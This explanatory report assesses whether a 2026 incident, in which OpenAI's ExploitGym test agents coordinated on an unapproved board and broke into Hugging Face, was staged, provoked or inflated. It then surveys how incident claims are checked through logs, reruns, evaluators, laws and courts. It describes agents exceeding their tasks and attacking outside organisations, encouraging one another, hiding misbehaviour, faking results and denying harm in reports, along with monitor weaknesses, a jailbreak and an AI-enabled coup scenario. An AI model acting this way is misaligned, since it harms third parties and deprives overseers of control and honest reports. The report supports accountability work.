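The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Figures such as the share of messages about Hugging Face are therefore estimates. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

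These limits affect some accusations more than others. The board and the transcripts would be good evidence that agents organised the attack among themselves even if the count of 700 were off by a hundred. They are poor evidence on whether OpenAI guarded its agents competently, because the investigators were not asked to examine that.

### Could the companies have staged it?

Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI had admitted anything. For the attack to be a hoax, the two companies would have had to agree on it beforehand, or OpenAI's staff would have had to break into Hugging Face themselves and blame their models.

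The two companies' records are consistent. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that the intruder got in with a malicious dataset and spread over a weekend. In OpenAI's transcripts, an agent found a way to use a malicious dataset early on Saturday 11 July, and other agents were moving through Hugging Face's systems by that afternoon. OpenAI had read the 16 July post before it gave any transcripts to METR, so the match does not completely rule out forgery. But a forger would have had to write over a thousand very long transcripts and 70,000 messages, all consistent with one another, within weeks.

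Hugging Face also had little reason to take part in a hoax. In its post about the attack, it had to admit that outsiders had reached its internal data and credentials. It complained that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, and said it had used a free Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. That was poor publicity for companies like OpenAI. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, so it would have risked prosecution over a hoax.

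The two companies were only partly opposed, though. Hugging Face hosts open models, and the breach gave it an argument for them. At the end of OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the incident "proves a point we've long believed" about working in the open. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cyber models and later signed an open letter against premature limits on open models. All of this came after the attack, so it looks like the two firms were trying to get some good out of a bad situation.

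A conspiracy would also have needed more people. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models did, and OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory to the maker. The owners of the four accounts on other services had their own records. This evidence makes staging very unlikely. The 16 July post is still the most useful single document for ruling it out, because OpenAI contributed to the fuller post-mortem that Hugging Face published at the end of the month, which makes the two companies' accounts of the attack less independent from then on.

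Misattribution is nearly as unlikely. Hugging Face could not identify the model from its own logs, so the attribution depends on OpenAI, but OpenAI was blaming itself. The remaining errors are small. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a single model in its headline, and the phrase about one model run 1,200 times makes the same mistake. METR found agents from at least two models on the board, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the internal model.

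### Did OpenAI provoke it?

The agents were being tested on hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block it. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that ExploitGym systems are meant to get round internet restrictions and break into servers, so no agent went rogue. He is right that the benchmark tests those skills, but each task specifies a piece of software to attack, and the test blocks internet access to keep agents on that target. The benchmark's design doesn't involve attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for much of the industry.

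In its post on the first day, OpenAI also disclosed that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation and that the production filters were off. Under the definition used here, an incident is provoked only if someone presents the behaviour as spontaneous, and OpenAI did not hide the set-up.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, which a company can use as they are or change, and OpenAI did not answer her question about this. The breakout would be more alarming if the prompt told the agents to stay inside the test environment, and would look more like obedience if it told them to succeed by any means.

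The transcripts give some indirect evidence on whether the attack was staged. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents on the board. An agent that believed its instructions covered the attack would have had no reason to think the attack was outside its tasks. Mynavi News, following OpenAI's report, describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers until another agent urged it on, and then treated the urging as permission.

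Other conditions clearly made trouble more likely. According to Forlini, some agents were allowed much more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, some of which were impossible. A very persistent model, given impossible tasks, a huge reasoning budget and no filters, attacked an outside company. Those conditions were OpenAI's choices or oversights, but the attack itself was not.

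The obvious control would be to run the same test with the normal safeguards on. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, ordinary customers are less likely to see anything like this. But how well the safeguards work was outside METR's scope, so the claim comes from OpenAI alone.

### How autonomous was it?

The charge of inflation depends on whether the words "autonomous" and "rogue" are accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that there was "no human in the loop". His company tests models for AI developers, so it has an interest in people taking such events seriously, but the evidence supports him if the phrase refers to the attack itself. People chose the test and the conditions, but agents chose the target, divided up the work and carried out the steps, none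 of which anyone at OpenAI approved. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI's models, kept the word "autonomous" in its later reconstruction. Bode quotes the reconstruction in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, but otherwise thinks the coverage was overheated.

"Rogue" is harder to defend, because it suggests an agent with purposes of its own, and these agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI didn't use the word in its post of 21 July, which described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Two days later, Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, wrote that OpenAI had announced its models "had gone rogue", and NPR's headline also attributed the idea to the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published both Sherman's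 article and the September article blaming human decisions. As with the Air Force drone, some of the inflation came from the coverage rather than the source.

Higgins quotes stronger claims about the attack. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages, and Congressman Ted Lieu wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Higgins thinks this goes far beyond what happened, but METR's findings support Lieu more than Higgins allows. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR calls it the designated successor to the agent that started the board, which comes close to "selected a leader". Other agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from them, though "kamikaze" is a lurid word for that. Wildeford's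 "AI society" was a few days of cooperation among the 1,200 agents on the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands launched.

Higgins errs in the other direction, by deflating the story. He describes the agents as coordinating "as they were instructed to do" and leaving messages because their makers had programmed them to. The investigators found that OpenAI had meant the agents to be fully isolated and had not approved the board. His version has some basis, because OpenAI does train agents to communicate in other settings, and Forlini reports that unintended communication then rose sharply during training.

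OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and the critics have a better case on novelty. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes for the research group Epoch AI that expert assessments and hacking tests had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Security researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* found the attack loud, its techniques old, and its success avoidable. WeLiveSecurity reports from the Black Hat security conference in August that the attack was not too fast to stop. None of these writers disputes that it happened. It does seem to have been new for a developer's own test agents to break into another company unasked, so "unprecedented" is fair for that but misleading for the hacking techniques.

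The damage was real but limited. Mynavi News reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator rights on one, and took private data and credentials for the company's Slack workspace. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

An expert interviewed by Live Science recommends separating the technical evidence from the marketing narrative. He sees no contradiction between the AI acting with considerable autonomy and security having failed, and this seems the best reading. Policy writers worry more about how the word "rogue" affects investigations. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that inquiries focused on the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself by drawing attention away from the test design and management's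 decisions. In their view, the word can exaggerate what the AI did while playing down what the company did.

### What came out late

There is more evidence of minimising than of staging or inflating. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". A casual reader would think that OpenAI caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. The statement is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned credentials for OpenAI's own package server, and Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days earlier. The next paragraph of OpenAI's post does, though, credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

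The post also left out the incident of 5 July. OpenAI's staff described some of the earlier activity at Black Hat on 5 August, and three weeks later the company acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That report contained less evidence than the others. Forlini contrasts its 37 pages, almost all text, with Hugging Face's post-mortem, which is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from the company's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of the models' own reasoning, which the METR report quotes at length.

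The number of other victims also grew. On 28 July OpenAI mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties whose security controls its models may have bypassed or whose websites they may have harmed. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) quotes a summary that lists governments and universities among them, and he accuses the company of dragging its feet throughout and of calling attacks "interactions".

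Part of this has innocent explanations. The September cases came out of a much wider review of training and testing, which OpenAI promised after the attack and could not have finished in July. Mowshowitz, who criticises the slow pace, grants in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI had too many incidents to sort through quickly and was letting the affected organisations decide whether to go public. OpenAI maintains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case it has found, which is consistent with what it wrote in July. But OpenAI chose the order in which facts appeared, and the unflattering ones tended to come later. The METR and Redwood investigation ends on 13 July and covers only the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of the rest.

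## Who can check an incident claim, and with what powers?

Outsiders could test OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face had kept its own records. Many incident claims have no second set of records. Forensic firms, evaluators, reporters, regulators and courts can investigate those claims, but most see only what the company agrees to show, and few can force anyone to hand over evidence.

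### Comparing logs

The most direct check is to compare the victim's logs with the provider's. If an agent broke into a company's servers, both sets of logs should show its connections at the same times. Hugging Face logged thousands of events, each of which gave investigators a chance to spot a mismatch. If someone had invented the attack, the victim's logs would show no intrusion, and if a human had carried it out, the provider would have no matching model requests.

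A good match says less about whether somebody provoked the incident, since that depends on the instructions the agent received.

When an agent misbehaves entirely inside a developer's systems, the provider and the victim are the same company, so there is no independent evidence to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR worked with access that the companies provided. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

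The logs may also be incomplete. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. Weak monitoring mostly causes a company to miss real incidents, but it also makes its statement that nothing happened less reliable.

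### Hired experts and independent evaluators

A forensic firm can help establish whether the logs are genuine. Its staff copy the affected machines and look for deleted entries, gaps and conflicting timestamps. This would help in the invented hospital case, where the technician who deleted the scans might also have access to the server log. But the client pays the firm, chooses which machines it examines and normally decides whether to publish the findings, so the public may learn only that outside experts agreed.

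Explaining why a model acted takes different skills from comparing logs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes its name from the idea of a limited AI incident that alerts the public or governments to a larger danger. It argues that a bad action alone does not prove that a model knowingly worked against its developer, because the action may have had a benign reason. When researchers have looked further into alarming behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. By investigating motives, evaluators can catch inflated claims that a comparison of logs would miss. Two sets of logs can agree on every action even when the public account gets the motive wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack did.

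After that attack, METR said that investigators doing a thorough outside review would need to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder. The work could take weeks or months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that METR and Redwood's own visit to OpenAI lasted six days, that OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that one of the AI agents that read the evidence had taken part in the hack.

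### Rerunning the incident

Rerunning an incident requires nobody's permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by a team at Texas A&M University, treats each incident report as a claim about cause and tests it with a system called ROGUE-AI. One case is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the incident report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

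The team builds two copies of the situation, offline and with made-up data. In one copy, the software's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. Each model then attempts the task several times in both copies. The quantity of interest is

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard absent),

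where the hazard is whatever the report blames. If τ is above zero for a model, the blamed cause does make that model more likely to do the harm. In the Replit case, current models wiped the records in about half the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. A program inspects the final state of the files to decide whether harm occurred, because agents are poor witnesses. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

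The study's 89% success rate, out of 108 replications, counts a replication as reproduced if even one session ended in harm. The 96 successes break down as follows:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models did harm significantly more often with the hazard than without it | 32 |
| Current models did harm, but too rarely for a firm conclusion | 23 |
| Current models did harm, but there was no control to compare | 2 |
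| Only older or weaker models did harm | 23 |
| Harm appeared after changes, such as more turns or a missing product detail | 16 |

For 32 of the 108 (about 30%), there is therefore strong evidence that the blamed cause still produces the harm in current models. Results for older models still help check a claim, since an incident from 2025 may well have involved one of those models.

A successful rerun shows only that an event could have happened. Suppose the hospital technician deleted the scans himself and said the agent had confused files with matching names. Agents do make that kind of mistake, so a rerun might well support his story. Only the logs could show that the agent never ran the delete command.

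A failed rerun doesn't prove that a report is false. In 12 replications, the team never reproduced the reported incident. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud operations, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Reports also seldom include the model's version or the instructions it was given.

Reruns are least useful for checking provoked incidents. The researchers add no pressure or hints beyond those in the report, so if someone concealed an instruction, the rerun lacks it too. If the agents do the harm anyway, the hidden instruction wasn't necessary. If they don't, nobody can tell whether someone hid an instruction or innocently left out a detail. The study also excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

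Reruns are more useful for judging whether a surprising behaviour is plausible. To test the start of the Hugging Face incident, the team ran 70 agents in separate containers and left half of them without a key they needed. When a line in the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, although nobody had told them to use the board. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 posted. This supports OpenAI's claim that agents began coordinating unprompted. The reruns didn't test the break-in, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that the team could not rebuild.

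### What reporters can establish

Before any rerun, the Texas team's software compared 253 incident reports with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected details in 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Two reports contradicted their sources, and the software could not confirm the other seven. One of the contradicted reports was a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed the deletion on human error.

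These figures suggest that outright false stories are rare in the public record and small errors are common. They can't measure how many false stories the detailed sources contain, because a company that lied in its post-mortem would have passed this test.

Journalists can do better than a desk comparison by finding people who were there, getting documents from them and asking companies questions that their announcements don't answer. But they cannot compel a reply, and when a company doesn't give one, as OpenAI didn't when Forlini asked about the prompt, readers learn only that the question is open.

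### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already inside a company could check an incident while the records are fresh, without waiting for an invitation.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work itself and that it and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

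METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which followed in October, is more convincing. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They will publish their own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic has given up its right to block. Anthropic may still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details, but METR can describe what was removed and say whether it agrees. METR has since published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Tom's Guide, it is also investigating the cases where Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems.

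The main objection to Anthropic's scheme is its size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares the scheme to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell notes that those inspectors work in whole teams and have decades of established procedure. He is right about a general audit, but checking one disputed incident is a smaller job, and six people with full access could do it much better than three people did in six days at OpenAI.

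OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

| Group | Task at OpenAI | Terms that matter for incident claims |
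|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two published reports; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which is training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run; a wider test of monitoring is still under discussion |
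| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't share results on internal-only models with the public |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase doesn't include that. Apollo's task comes closest. Among other claims, it will test whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use, so it might find an attempt that OpenAI had hidden. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

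Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

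The White House accord of 29 September extends outside checking to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agree to have technical controls, an internal oversight team, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. The auditor checks whether a company's controls and monitoring work, but has no duty to check whether the company's public account of an incident is true. An auditor who tests the monitoring will probably still notice an incident that the monitoring recorded and the company never mentioned.

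### What developers must report

American federal law doesn't require AI developers in general to report safety incidents, though states and the European Union have gone further. President Trump's AI task force discussed national reporting standards in November 2026 but announced no requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The article also reports that companies often disclosed the year's breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

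| Law | Who must report | Deadline and recipient | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
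| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, to the state | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading information |

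The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, requires a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Much depends on what the law counts as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most cases both SB 53 and the EU Act count an event as an incident only if it has already caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to harm. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

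SB 53 makes an exception for a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, which is reportable without confirmed harm. The clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, which should keep ordinary provoked behaviour out of the state's files. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers agents that deceived their developer in the process.

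### Would the rules catch an invented incident?

Legislators wrote these duties mainly to stop companies hiding incidents, but the false-statement rules could also apply to a developer that made one up. A company that falsely announced that its model had nearly caused a catastrophe would risk a fine in California, although SB 53 excuses statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. If a company exaggerated a modest break-in, the rule might not apply, because it concerns catastrophic risk. Exaggeration below that level is the most likely kind, and the state laws are weakest against it.

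AI incident-reporting laws focus mainly on developers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which the public can also report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A false report from a rival, a campaigner or an anonymous user could be punished only if it broke some other law. The most useful one in the United States makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Someone who invents a break-in is therefore in more legal danger if they report it to the FBI than if they post about it on X.

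Punishment also requires somebody to discover the lie. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect their systems. To check a developer's account of a model escaping its controls, the office would have to ask the same developer for evidence.

International proposals have the same gap. Gomez and colleagues suggest eight criteria for deciding whether governments should respond to an incident together. An assessor first asks whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence. Assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control would then trigger escalation immediately, even if no one has been harmed. For other incidents, the assessor considers severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Several small incidents with a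 common cause can count as one.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot. The team looked for incidents that a system would miss and found several kinds, such as psychological harm that builds up over many conversations. It did not test what happens when a report is false.

That omission matters most for the immediate triggers. The team takes the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. This makes sense, since waiting for deaths would defeat the purpose. But laboratories in other countries can test a smallpox sample, whereas the evidence for a developer's claim to have lost control of a model is on the developer's own servers, and there may be no outside victim yet. Early triggers therefore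 apply when a false claim is hardest to check. The question about confidence in AI causation could help if it required evidence from someone other than the party making the claim.

### Who can demand the logs?

Evaluators see a company's logs by agreement, and the accord doesn't change that. Regulators can do more. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, fine them for withholding it or giving misleading answers, and evaluate the models itself. These powers are for checking compliance with the Act, so they are better suited to investigating a developer that hid or distorted a serious incident than a hoax by an outsider.

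In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to produce documents and ask a court to enforce the order, and it has opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs. It polices deceptive or unfair business practices, which might include a company inflating an incident to sell its security products, but probably not a campaign group spreading the same story to win support for a pause in AI development.

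State attorneys general also have investigative powers, and in OpenAI's case they have commitments to enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's restructuring, says the attorneys general secured commitments covering decisions about how to test models, whether to supervise them and how quickly to resume after an incident. An attorney general who doubted OpenAI's account of an incident would have reason to ask for the records behind those decisions.

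Courts have the broadest powers to obtain evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena third parties such as a cloud host, and witnesses testify under oath. A judge could order a company to hand over a transcript it had refused to show an evaluator. But somebody must first have grounds to sue, the process can take years, and a settlement may keep the documents private. Police can move faster with a warrant if they suspect a crime, but they must first decide that a strange claim about an AI is worth investigating. Courts and police can obtain only records that still exist.

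A government that is the victim of an incident can examine its own logs without a legal order. In September 2026 the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals, including Medicare statistics. Its officials could compare their logs with whatever OpenAI gave them, which put them in a strong position to catch a false account. Outsiders, though, would have to trust the government's description of its logs.

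## What could a government gain, and could it make a false incident believed?

Some governments would like more power over AI, and a frightening incident could help them get it, whether or not it happened as they describe. Governments also ask the public to trust evidence it can't see far more often than companies or campaigners do.

### Four powers and the laws behind them

A government might want to decide who gets scarce compute, require developers to get a licence before training a model, take over a developer, or cut foreign rivals off from chips and models. An American president already has some of these powers.

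| Power | Closest American law | What the president must show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or ration compute | Defense Production Act, Title I | For priority contracts, his own judgment that they promote the national defence. To ration a material across the civilian market, a finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption |
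| License training | None | Congress would have to pass a law |
| Take over a developer | Only narrow laws, such as one on factories that refuse military orders | A refused order, or in some cases a war |
| Cut off foreign rivals | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA); export controls | For IEEPA, a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. For export controls, national security or foreign policy grounds, with no emergency |

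The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and make businesses accept defence contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. A cloud company might have to give the military access to its chips before other customers. The original Act also let the government requisition property, which would be the obvious way to take over a developer, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

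Presidents have used the Defense Production Act on AI without an AI incident prompting them. In October 2023 Joe Biden relied on it in an order that made developers report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has to renew the Defense Production Act periodically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the December 2025 extension ran only to 30 September 2026, although a few provisions do not expire. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. An administration short of votes for a renewal would gain something from an alarming story before the vote.

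IEEPA is stricter because it requires the threat to come largely from abroad. The Hugging Face attack would have been a poor fit, since the agents belonged to one American company and broke into another. An official who wanted to use IEEPA would gain more from falsely blaming an incident on a foreign model or state than from claiming that an American AI had rebelled.

For most of these powers, the president decides whether he has met the test, and courts have seldom questioned presidents' claims that an emergency exists. A false incident would therefore add little to the legal case for directing compute or cutting off foreigners. It would help more with licensing or a takeover, because Congress would probably have to pass a new law and would need a reason to do so.

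### Why a leader might want the best AI to himself

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a more ambitious motive than regulation. It concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Rulers today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer face that check.

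This advantage depends on other people not having equally good systems, because rival groups that had them could keep each other in check. Forethought expects that heads of state could demand special access on national security grounds. It also thinks governments might merge developers into a single project, to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states or to pool compute. A congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

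One of Forethought's scenarios includes a false incident. A head of state has put all frontier AI development under a new agency and kept a superhuman AI workforce for himself. He uses it to carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. In this report's terms, the attack is real but misattributed. He already controls the AI before the attack, and he uses the attack to get powers over everything else.

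A leader could tell the same story with a runaway AI as the culprit. A foreign government can deny an accusation and publish evidence, but only the developer could do that for an AI system. The developer would have provider logs, though, and good reason to disclose them if the public blamed its model for a national disaster.

The scenario is a short illustration, and Forethought doesn't estimate how likely it is. The whole argument assumes systems far more capable than those that existed when the paper came out in April 2025. Two other parts of the argument make staging look less attractive. Forethought worries that leaders with exclusive access would hide how capable their systems are, and a spectacular incident would attract the scrutiny they wanted to avoid. It also suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had a good chance. Such a person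 would be more likely to exaggerate a real incident than to risk inventing one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the American government put pressure on Anthropic without claiming that any AI incident had happened. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but would not allow their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports threats to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that it is too important to do without.

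It was uncertain whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that this depended on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding, and that the ambiguities in the law could favour either side. The Pentagon used the supply-chain label instead. Some defence contractors soon stopped using Claude while others waited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

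The two courts disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the August decision of Rita Lin, a federal judge in California. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She also found that it had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

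On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might change the model to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was the kind of risk the law covers.

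In one court, a fear about the future was enough, and the government did not have to show that Claude had ever failed on a mission. In the other, the government lost partly because it had no evidence of danger, which a sabotage incident would have supplied. This is about the clearest legal motive for a false incident in the 2026 record. But faking one during the lawsuit would have been risky, because Anthropic could have demanded the records.

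The Pentagon's victory was also limited. It can remove Claude from its own work and bar contractors from using it there, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government or give the Pentagon the version it first asked for, without the restrictions.

### Evidence that the public can't read

The Pentagon had to defend its label in court, but in June the Commerce Department acted faster and with less explanation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying,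 Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

Officials cited national security but gave no specifics in the letter. Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and says it had received only verbal evidence of one. As Anthropic describes it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says other companies' public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

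*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the jailbreak finding came from Amazon. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

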